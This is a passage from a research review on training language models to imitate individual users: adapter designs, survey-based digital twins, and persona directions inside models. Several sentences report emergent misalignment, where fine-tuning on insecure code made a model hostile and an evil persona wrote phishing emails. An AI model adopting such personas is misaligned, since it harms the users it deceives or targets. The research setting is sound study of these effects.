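Directions that don't depend on anyone's identity can account for about two-thirds to four-fifths of the overlap. Real users' directions added another 14 to 21 percentage points, which suggests that there are also recurring personal differences. Only 2% to 4% of a user's correction lay in the directions that the earlier shared adapter used, so the common part doesn't merely repeat that adapter.

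An OPPU adapter in this study has 4.19 million parameters per user, but much of it encodes the task and habits that many users share. A developer can train those parts jointly and lose little that is specific to each user. Users therefore need less separate capacity than the size of their adapters suggests, which makes interference less of a concern.

But coverage doesn't measure which way each user moves along a direction. Suppose one direction controls how often exclamation marks appear. If Tom's adapter pushes up along it and Mira's pushes down, the overlap still counts as complete. If they share an adapter without labels, the two pushes partly cancel and both get a middling rate. With a personal coefficient for the shared direction, each can keep their own rate. The overlap therefore supports sharing directions, but not giving everyone the same correction.

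### Whether one user's correction suits another

Two further tests by Sui and colleagues show why the personal coefficients matter. In one, the researchers kept each user's private adapter fixed and, for every new question, calculated how the loss would change if they slightly strengthened the adapter along each of eight common directions. They ranked the directions by that change and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

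For news categories, rankings of directions by how much they helped had an average correlation of 0.40 between two questions from the same user and 0.06 between questions from different users. For film tags, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. It was therefore almost impossible to predict which directions would help one user from which had helped another. Differences between a user's own questions also made up 61% of the variation in rankings for news and 83% for film tags, so even a private adapter applies the same correction to questions that need different ones.

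In the other test, Sui and colleagues examined whether a person's history could be used to correct the model's predictions of that person's future answers. The model had only the shared adapter. For each of up to 32 of a user's past records, they calculated a small change to the model's internal activations that would lower the loss, then averaged these changes. They removed the part that merely favoured particular answers, such as a general preference for the tag "comedy". Then they checked whether the remaining change was in a direction that would lower the loss on the user's new questions.

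The user's own history helped, on average, on both tasks. The researchers repeated the test with the history of a random other user, and with that of someone who had given a similar mix of answers. For film tags, neither borrowed history had an effect distinguishable from zero. For news categories, both had a negative average effect, so another person's correction would have made the predictions slightly worse. This comes close to measuring how much leakage between users would harm predictions, although the researchers swapped the histories deliberately and didn't train one model on the users together.

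### Eight numbers per user

LINEUP puts these findings together. The user's history first narrows the shared components to some candidates, the current question adjusts their weights, and four components, each of rank 4, act on each request. The system then adds a small personal correction to the activations h at certain layers:

h′ = h + Vc

All users share the matrix V, and each user has a separate list of eight numbers, c, which is the only part that changes for a new user. A shared function estimates c from the user's history, and a short round of training on that history then refines it.

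When Sui and colleagues removed parts of the system, accuracy on film tags changed as follows.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 64.5% |
| Eight numbers guessed from the history, without refinement | 63.9% |
| No eight numbers | 63.4% |
| Also no adjustment to the question | 58.5% |
| No eight numbers, random candidate components | 49.7% |
| Shared adapter alone | 47.0% |

The eight trained numbers contribute only about one point. Most of the personalisation comes from choosing suitable shared components, and most of the benefit disappears with random candidates. The system therefore uses more personal information than "eight numbers per user" suggests, because it also needs an encoding of the user's whole history to choose the components.

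LINEUP outperformed OPPU without using any private matrices, which suggests that the part of a private adapter outside the common directions was mostly noise, or at least not needed for these tasks. This doesn't settle whether joint training worsens results for any user, because the shared components were trained on one set of users and tested on another.

### A small private remainder

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, reach a similar conclusion by another route, but their results give the private part a larger role. They trained one adapter BA on all users' records together, froze it, and placed a small personal matrix c between its halves. They also added a thin private adapter ba:

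W_user = W₀ + sBcA + s′ba

Here s and s′ are fixed scaling factors. The matrix c reweights and recombines the shared directions for each user, and ba adds directions specific to that user. With ba at rank 4, the system stores 11.4 million numbers per user, compared with 167.8 million for the rank-64 OPPU adapters in this study.

Unlike the OPPU tests, these include an adapter trained on the test users together, without labels. The scores below are ROUGE-1.

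| Writing task | Untuned model | Pooled adapter | Pooled plus private (OPPU) | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 35.0 | 34.9 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Product reviews | 34.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Posts on a topic | 28.9 | 26.6 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| News headlines | 13.1 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 21.5 |
| Paper titles | 39.1 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 50.8 |

On topic writing, pooled training scored lower than no training, and private adapters raised scores on every task, by 2.0 to 6.6 points. *PLUME* says that pooled models blur the distinctions between users, which fits these scores. But a private adapter also adds training and weights. Training adapters on shuffled records, like those of the pseudo-users, would show how much of the gain comes from these additions alone.

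Like Sui and colleagues' work, the study found that large private adapters are wasteful. On abstracts, the best rank for the private part was about 4, and higher ranks did worse, probably because of overfitting. The two studies differ on where the personal information lies. In a more compact version of PLUME, removing the private correction for each layer did the most damage, and removing the matrix c did the least.

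One possible reason is that a pooled adapter trained without labels captures little of how people differ. The matrix c can only recombine output directions that the pooled adapter already uses, and Sui and colleagues found that such directions held just 2% to 4% of a user's correction. LINEUP's components did not have this limit, because their directions were trained specifically to distinguish users.

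### A hundred authors, one token each

Longer prose gives a model more chances to show a writer's style. Tang and colleagues, whose chess system borrowed from similar players, applied the same method to the 100 authors with the most text in Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They added a token for each author to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the tokens together with one shared adapter. As with new chess players, they started a new author's token as a weighted average of the closest matches, in this case two authors, and then trained only that token.

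They tested 30 new authors with up to 3,000 tokens of text each. With 2,000 tokens, the method reached an average perplexity of 16.55 on unseen text, compared with 16.84 for fitting a token directly to the original model. That is an improvement of under 2%, and 8 of the 30 authors did slightly worse. Some matches made sense, such as Robert Louis Stevenson for a pair of writers of boys' adventure stories, but others were odd. The token for Ray Bradbury began as two-thirds Emerson Hough, who wrote westerns, and one-third August Strindberg, the Swedish playwright, yet even that starting point helped a little.

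Part of the gain may come from training the shared adapter on many old books, regardless of which authors the matching network picked. Tang and colleagues also chose test authors whose writing the original model found hard to predict, so the improvement may be smaller for others. The matching network recognised the 100 authors with 94.7% accuracy, which shows that their styles differ, but doesn't show whether the language model keeps those styles apart when it writes. The study did not include single-author models for comparison.

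### Judged by people who know the person

Perplexity and word overlap don't measure whether an imitation would convince a friend. Shi and colleagues tested this through chats, with 12 imitated people and 114 acquaintances. The best fine-tuned imitation passed 44% of the time, and the best prompted one passed 25%. Each fine-tuned imitation learned from only one person's messages, so the study shows how single-person models behave but doesn't directly test joint training.

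Models fine-tuned to imitate people sometimes changed the subject abruptly or switched opinions in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues attribute these shifts to the training data, since real messages often respond to outside events that the model can't see. In a jointly trained model, a researcher could easily have mistaken such shifts for interference from another person's identity.

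The memory store made little difference to the overall pass rate, which was 42% without it. On topics that required personal knowledge, memory raised the average rating from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. On general topics it lowered the rating from 3.5 to 3.2, partly because the model sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation. Even when a model is trained on only one person, its imitation can therefore improve on facts while getting worse on style.

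More data from the person also helped. With memory, the pass rate was 25% after training on 500 examples, 35% after 4,000 and 44% with the full archive. Small losses from joint training would be hard to detect, because with about 100 conversations for each kind of model, a difference of less than roughly 13 percentage points could be due to chance.

### What LaMP leaves out

The finding that users' adapters overlap so much rests entirely on LaMP, whose tasks reveal little about a person. Its 15 film tags, listed in *ClusterRAG* (2026), include "comedy", "twist ending" and "based on a book". A private adapter can raise its score by learning that someone likes the "based on a book" tag, as one did in Tan and colleagues' example. In the rating task, the model predicts a user's star rating from the text of their review. Even the shared adapter misses by only 0.22 stars on average, because the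 review usually makes the rating clear.

The writing tasks come closer to imitation. *PROPER* (2025), which adds adapters for groups of users between the common and private ones, describes headlines and tweets as tests of an author's style. But the headlines in Tan and colleagues' data averaged 11 tokens and the tweets 18, which is too short to show much of a persona. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tests long answers and reports that personal context improves them by up to 39%. However, these answers are meant to suit the user and aren't necessarily what the user would say.

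Tan and colleagues point out another limit, that each user appears in only one task. Nobody checks whether the adapter that tags films as Mira would also writes or argues as she would. The tests would also miss most leakage. If the imitation of Mira tags a film as Tom would, the score records only one wrong tag, and anyone could have chosen that tag.

Learning many people's opinions may also cause more interference than learning their tags and titles. Theory predicts the most interference when two people answer the same question in opposite ways. This seldom happens in LaMP, because most inputs are the user's own review, abstract or article, which helps the model identify the writer. A question about nuclear power is the same for everyone, so the model can identify the person only from the speaker label and their earlier answers.

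## Survey-based digital twins

Surveys directly test whether a model can tell people apart, because everyone answers the same questions. Researchers usually make survey-based digital twins by putting one person's details into the prompt of an already trained model, so the twins show how well the model can tell people apart without training it on many people together.

### Two-hour interviews and 500 questions

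Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on social issues. Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes, along with a personality test and five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

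In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 is given a participant's material in its prompt and answers as that person. The researchers kept the test answers out of the prompt and dropped test questions that overlapped too much with the interview or other survey questions. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched 72.8% of participants' GSS answers. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and race, matched 60.4%. Always predicting the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%, so the demographic facts helped very little and the detailed material helped a good deal.

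*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset built for the same purpose, with answers from 2,058 US participants to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Participants spent an average of 2.42 hours answering over four waves, the last of which repeated some earlier questions.

Both studies repeated questions because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the GSS test, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which turns the GSS twins' 72.8% into 92%. The original 2024 version of the GSS study reported 85% on this scale. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for Twin-2K-500, or 87.7% of participants' own consistency.

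This scaling corrects for people's inconsistency, but it still counts correct answers that could be guessed without knowing the individual. Always choosing the most common GSS answer would score 59.3%, or 75% after scaling. A more informative measure is how far a twin gets from that 59.3% baseline towards the retest figure of 79.5%. The demographic twins cover about 5% of this distance and the detailed ones about 67%.

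Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit either. Suppose Mira has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question each time she is asked. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a twin that always answers yes matches her 80% of the time, so its scaled score would be 80/68, or about 118%. As with predicting chess moves, a model can match a person's answers more often than the person does by being less variable.

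### Hundreds of facts, almost the same accuracy

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. The prompt for each participant's twin contained about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers.

The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

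| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because two points on a short scale are seldom far apart. Giving the model a person's full record raises accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, and by 0.002 over giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correlation shows more benefit from the full record, because predicting the same answer for everyone doesn't raise it. But a correlation of 0.197 still means that the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

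Correlations can also mislead if researchers calculate them across one person's answers to many questions. Some statements get more agreement than others from almost everyone, so even a generic twin will get much of that pattern right. For Twin-2K-500, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found medium to large correlations across a person's answers. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers.

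### Subtracting the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, remove the part of each answer that is easy to predict before scoring a twin. They subtract the item mean, which is the average human answer to a question, from both the person's answer and the twin's. They then correlate the two sets of deviations over all people and questions, and square the correlation. The result, "de-meaned R²", is 0% if the deviations have no linear relation and 100% if the relation is exactly linear.

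Suppose support for nuclear power averages 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and support for a new runway averages 40. Two models each imitate both Mira and Tom.

| | Mira, nuclear | Mira, runway | Tom, nuclear | Tom, runway | Accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | | |
| Item means | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 85 | No deviations to correlate |
| Model A | 72 | 42 | 68 | 38 | 85 | 0% |
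| Model B | 70 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100% |

Mira's real deviations are +20 and −10, and Tom's are −10 and +20. Model A's deviations are +2 and +2 for Mira and −2 and −2 for Tom, which are unrelated to the real ones. Model A is still as accurate as the item means because its predictions stay close to those means. Model B is always 20 points too low, so it is less accurate, but it captures every difference between the two people. The example also shows a limit of de-meaned R², since Model B would be a bad substitute for either person until someone corrected its constant error.

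Ahn and colleagues applied both measures to four existing sets of predictions.

| Human answers and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 with full records | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

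The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four cases. It had an unfair advantage because it came from other people's real answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question wouldn't have. But this advantage doesn't explain why the models captured so little of people's deviations. Centring GPT-4.1's predictions on the model's own averages instead raised its score only to 5.7%.

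The small signal was real. Adding demographic facts to an empty prompt raised de-meaned R² from 0.1% to 2.2%, and the full record raised it to 4.4%. Across 10,000 random reassignments of the twins' answers among participants, the score never exceeded 0.04%. Such a reshuffle leaves every average and the overall spread of answers unchanged, as Wang and colleagues also point out.

Part of each human deviation is noise that no twin could predict. To estimate how much, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from people's general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question. For example, Mira supports nuclear power more than most people do but the runway less.

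The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of what the twins missed was predictable from those answers.

### When the facts bear on the question

A person's record helps most with questions related to what it contains. On ten questions about the participants' own support for policies, the twins recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered only 0.4%, although people's stable views differed almost as much. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of social attitudes, but in the economic games the twins with that material had an average error of 0.29, against 0.27 for the demographic twins.

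The best results for prompted twins come from a household survey with many related questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel from up to 766 facts about each. On 183 other questions from the same survey, the best twins reached an average correlation across people of 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. For one version of the twins, the personal facts raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over an empty prompt.

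The two results are compatible. The German panel study drew its test questions at random from the same pool as the facts in the prompt, so a twin might have to predict one detail of a person's job or housing after reading several others. Peng and colleagues instead tested new situations that the earlier questionnaire wasn't designed to predict. The German panel members, who include recent refugees, may also differ from one another in more obvious ways than participants in a psychology study do.

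Choosing the relevant facts can help even when the total information doesn't change. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) asked a model whether people would buy various products at the displayed price. The system first used 20 participants' answers about 20 products to identify which parts of a survey record mattered. It selected two themes, spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, which drew on just seven survey questions, and learned a written rule for when to use each.

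On 30 new people and 20 new products, exact accuracy measured against people's first answers rose from 0.573 with the full survey transcript to 0.623 with these summaries. Against their later answers, it rose from 0.558 to 0.626. The participants repeated their own answers 85% of the time. This is encouraging evidence from one small pricing task, but a rule that made every twin somewhat thriftier could also raise exact accuracy without distinguishing people better.

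Individual differences are harder to detect in ordinary writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-question personality test as each person. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of participants and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most participants scored high on openness, so a model could do well on average by treating everyone as open. Two smaller models reached an error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

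Posts did improve GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness, especially for the least agreeable quarter when the model answered the whole questionnaire at once. Llama's and Mistral's predictions also reflected some individual differences in conscientiousness. Given people's actual personality scores, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. For at least those two traits, inferring a personality from posts seems harder for GPT-4 than acting out a described personality.

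### Fine-tuning one model on many respondents

Except for the fine-tuned Qwen model in the table, the twins discussed so far got all their information about their person from a prompt. Results from models fine-tuned on many respondents are more relevant to identity interference, but they conflict.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, fine-tuning made the models worse at distinguishing people. Peng and colleagues had trained one of them, GPT-4.1, on participants' earlier survey answers and tested it on the same participants' answers in new studies. The Twin-2K-500 project had lightly trained another, GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 participants.

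| Measure | GPT-4.1, before and after | GPT-4.1-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question-specific signal recovered, % of variance | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
| General-tendency signal recovered, % of variance | 1.55 → 2.22 | 1.99 → 0.89 |
| Spread of answers, as a share of the human spread | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Correlation between model and human item means | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
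| Average error in item means, points out of 100 | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

This doesn't look like blending, which should make different people's answers more alike. After fine-tuning, the answers were almost as varied as real ones but matched the right people less well. Leakage could cause that, if the model gave Mira answers it had learned from other participants. Ordinary damage from fine-tuning could also cause it, and Peng and colleagues did notice that the tuned GPT-4.1 followed instructions less reliably.

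General damage to the model may explain the 20-point error in the averages, which occurred only at temperature zero. At temperature 0.7, the error rose much less, from 8.0 to 10.2 points, yet de-meaned R² still fell from about 3.1% to 1.6%. So the badly wrong averages don't fully explain the loss of individual signal. But a model trained on one participant alone might have deteriorated in the same way, and nobody trained one for comparison.

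Much of the problem seems to come from new questions. Ahn and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. One version scored a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the studies in its training data but only 0.73% on 40 others. A second version, trained to prefer real answers to incorrect ones, scored 3.65% on the training studies and 1.83% on the others. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77%. The fine-tuned models had learned something about how people answered particular questions, or had memorised some of the answers, and this helped little on the other studies.

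Training on many respondents helps a model predict new people's answers to the questions it was trained on. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' interviews, survey answers and GSS answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers to the same GSS questions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, reached 72.8%. Learning the most common answers can explain only part of the gain, because an adapter trained on the same GSS answers but given only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2%.

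Ridge regression, a much simpler method, shows a similar benefit. This standard statistical model gives each fact about a person a weight. Ahn and colleagues fitted one to other participants' answers to each question. Using the same survey records as the twins, it achieved a de-meaned R² of 9.0% in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. The regression learned how the facts in a record relate to a particular question from other people's answers, knowledge the prompted twins lacked.

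*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on survey responses predicted individual party choices better than untuned models, including the much larger GPT-4o, though the advantage shrank when the training sets were extremely small. But fine-tuning may not help models rank questions by their average answer. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that it improved only predictions of which questions would divide people most.

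These gains show that training on many people can improve a model's use of information about someone new. The tests used people who weren't in the training data, so they don't show whether the identities the model was trained on interfere with one another.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, tested imitations of people who were in the training data, using questions left out of their training records. Each person had only about 20 to 40 answers. They compared one adapter shared by everyone, OPPU's combination of a shared and a private adapter, and their own system, which adds a much smaller private correction. The table shows accuracy with Llama 2.

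| Survey | Shared adapter | Shared plus private (OPPU) | Aplaud+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 63.9% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Trust in science | 70.5% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Family and relationships | 57.7% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Economic inequality | 46.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
| General Social Survey | 37.9% | 37.0% | 39.7% |

Private weights usually helped, as they did for users' writing, and the small correction beat the large private adapter on every survey. The shared adapter may have smoothed over individual differences, but the private parts again received extra training, which could also explain the gain. The choice of shared adapter mattered just as much. With Mistral as the base model, one variant with no private weights scored 56.5% on the General Social Survey, against 46.1% for Aplaud+. Li and colleagues didn't train an adapter on one respondent alone, and with only 20 to 40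 answers it would probably have overfitted.

### Averaging without joint training

Answers from GPT-4.1's prompted twins varied only 63% as much as people's answers, and a model given people's posts often still assigned near-average personality scores to those with extreme ones. In neither case was the model fine-tuned on other target people, so drift towards the average in a jointly trained model does not by itself prove interference.

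A good forecaster would show some of this drift too. If a record explains only 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations, the predictions with the smallest squared error should vary 0.21 times as much as people's real answers (√0.044 ≈ 0.21). GPT-4.1's answers varied about three times as much as that. Its twins differed from one another less than real people do, but more than the predictive power of the records justified. This helps explain why predicting the item mean was more accurate.

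Twins' answers also drift towards the base model's usual answers, which may be far from the human average. Zhang and Ma found that twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95% of cases on a Twin-2K-500 task that tests whether an arbitrary number sways people's estimates. When asked about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. Instruction tuning may contribute, since Kang and colleagues found that it narrows a model's range of replies in conversation.

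A survey version of the single-person comparison would train one model on Mira's answers alone and another on her answers plus those of other respondents. If the second model had a lower de-meaned R² on questions she had answered twice, joint training would be the likely cause. A twin given her answers only in its prompt would show how much averaging happens without fine-tuning.

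## How personas are represented inside the model

Surveys and role-play tests can show that an imitation of Mira has drifted towards the average, but not what changed inside the model. To find that out, researchers examine activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token the model reads or writes. If training on Tom changes how the model represents Mira, the change should appear in these numbers.

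### Finding a persona's direction

Each layer of a typical model with 8 billion weights produces 4,096 numbers per token, which together mark a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A persona direction is the average shift in that point when the model takes on a persona. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual method for traits such as "evil". They prompt the model to answer the same questions once with the trait and once with its opposite. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the remaining replies of each kind, and subtract:

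v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The direction for a whole character is usually found by taking the model's average activations when it replies as that character and subtracting its average activations when it replies without a persona. Suppose activations had only three numbers. If they average (5, 2, 7) when the model replies as Tom and (1, 2, 6) when it answers the same questions without a persona, Tom's direction is (4, 0, 1). Using the same questions for both averages removes most of the questions' own effect.

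A direction found this way might correlate with the persona without causing it. Researchers test this by adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering. If the replies take on the trait even though the prompt didn't ask for it, the direction affects behaviour.

These directions form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable ones in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, after about 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. A model therefore already has directions for many traits before a developer fine-tunes it on Mira and Tom, and fine-tuning can reuse them.

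### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from analyst and tutor to ghost and swarm, in three open models. They combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. Another model classified each reply as adopting the role fully, partly or not at all. Full and partial role-play produced separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

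The researchers used principal component analysis to find out how these vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

The first component was similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the roles, a direction close to this first component. Gemma's pretrained version had nearly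 identical components when it processed the chat version's replies, so the structure probably predates assistant training.

The main components may not be enough to describe a particular person. The roles were general types, chosen with the help of an AI model, and 30% of the variation between them lay outside those components. Two people who are both terse and vegetarian might differ only in that remaining 30%.

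### Shared circuits, different positions

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use this research to ask which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind. To explain how a model can produce so many characters, they argue that certain directions inside it work as gates, which determine which of its existing abilities and associations it uses. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it hostile when people ask about politics or dinner guests. The code examples can't plausibly have taught it those answers, so it must already have been able to produce them. Steering the model along a single direction has a similar effect.

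Training can work through the same mechanism as steering. A simple adapter can learn to add a constant vector b to the activations. If b is a multiple of an existing persona direction v, this has exactly the same effect as steering along v. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports part of this account, because it found the persona subspace in a chat model before any harmful fine-tuning.

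Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that personas largely share the same circuits and differ mainly in their position along a few directions. This would let a model with limited capacity represent more characters than if each had its own circuits. The evidence they cite includes a direction that measures how much a model favours a task. It responds strongly to creative writing when the model is the default assistant, and to writing a phishing email when the model has an evil persona, so both personas seem to use the same mechanism for preferences.

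A comparison of individual speakers partly supports this. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split a small Gemma model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the default assistant with a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. At an early layer, all five speakers shared 24 of the 108 selected features. At a late layer they shared only 9 of 196, because features for each character's manner and subject matter had appeared, such as "childlike" for the dog. These counts understate the sharing, since the researchers had already removed features that were about equally active everywhere.

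The characters also kept some of the assistant's habits. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers, including the dog. An imitation of Mira may therefore be more comforting than the real Mira, even if the developer never trains on anyone else.

Besides differing in position, personas can change how concepts relate to one another. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on scales such as good to bad and liberal to conservative. Without a persona, these two scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" also tended to be nearer "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" did (0.79). Most other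 relations stayed similar. For example, "lawyer" remained close to "attorney" under both personas. If Mira and Tom disagree about politics, a shared model may have to keep two arrangements of the same concepts.

### Straight lines and curved surfaces

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSONA* that persona directions often combine like ordinary vectors, so developers can build a personality by adding them. Adding the directions for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised a model's scores on both traits. But the directions weren't fully independent, and those for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way. Some traits were also harder to change. Strong steering raised the model's carelessness from 3 to 96 out of 100, but its self-interest only from 8 to 21. The researchers attribute the smaller increase to safety training.

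Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that such irregularities arise because personas lie on a curved surface. They recorded the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each as the models answered 40 questions in about 2,000 personas, then subtracted the activations for the same questions without a persona. The resulting set of points had roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. This range isn't directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' 4 to 19 components, because those only had to cover 70% of the variation.

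A straight line between two points on a curved surface can leave the surface, as a tunnel between two cities does. Xu and colleagues therefore measured distance along chains of neighbouring personas. They tested this measure on sets containing a reference persona and two others, one of which behaved much more like the reference than the other did. In Llama, the more similar persona was closer to the reference in 62.1% of sets by straight-line distance and in 68.2% by distance along the surface, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About two percentage points of this gain came from giving more weight to unusual kinds of difference, which doesn't require curvature.

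They also steered models to points between two personas. For the quarter of pairs where the curved path differed most from the straight line, Llama's replies had a coherence score of 0.72 along the curved path and 0.58 along the straight line. On nearly flat stretches, the two methods did about equally well. The score measures how similar a model's replies are to one another, so repetitive replies would also score well. But human raters also found replies from the curved path more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5, against 3.41 for the straight line.

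Professional personas such as teachers and engineers formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were more isolated. The differences in curvature remained when Xu and colleagues compared regions with similar densities of personas, so uneven sampling doesn't fully explain them.

### What shared dimensions predict

When several personas share the same few dimensions, a change meant for one of them is more likely to affect another. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. In 20 dimensions, it is about 1/√20, or 0.22. Suppose training on Tom shifts the model along his direction, and part of that shift applies regardless of the speaker label. In 20 dimensions, each unit of that part would typically move the model 0.22 units towards Mira's direction or away from it, compared with 0.016 units in 4,096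 dimensions.

This predicts leakage of broad traits such as warmth, formality or caution. It has little bearing on whether the imitation of Mira will mention Biscuit, since a dog's name isn't a position on a general personality scale. Leakage should also be worst between people who are close in the space. Mira and Tom are probably closer to the crowded professional personas than to the isolated fictional ones, so experiments on Voldemort and Hermione may underestimate the problem for ordinary people.

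An adapter that learns one constant shift for everyone should blend people together. For two people, the shift that minimises squared distance from both of their directions is the midpoint between them. If personas lie on a curved surface, that midpoint may resemble no persona the model has learned, so the blend could also be less coherent than either person. An ideal model of the unlabelled mixture would avoid this, because each of its replies would suit one of the two people.

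Mixing two directions doesn't always produce an average, though. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) extracted directions from passages associated with the films of Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese, then steered a model with weighted mixtures of the two. A classifier gave the output a probability of almost 1 of being in Spielberg's style when the weights were equal, and 0.97 when Scorsese had three-quarters of the weight. But the probability was still 0.49 with the Scorsese direction alone, so that direction may have been too weak to produce a recognisable Scorsese style. The study also steered an existing model rather than training one on either director.

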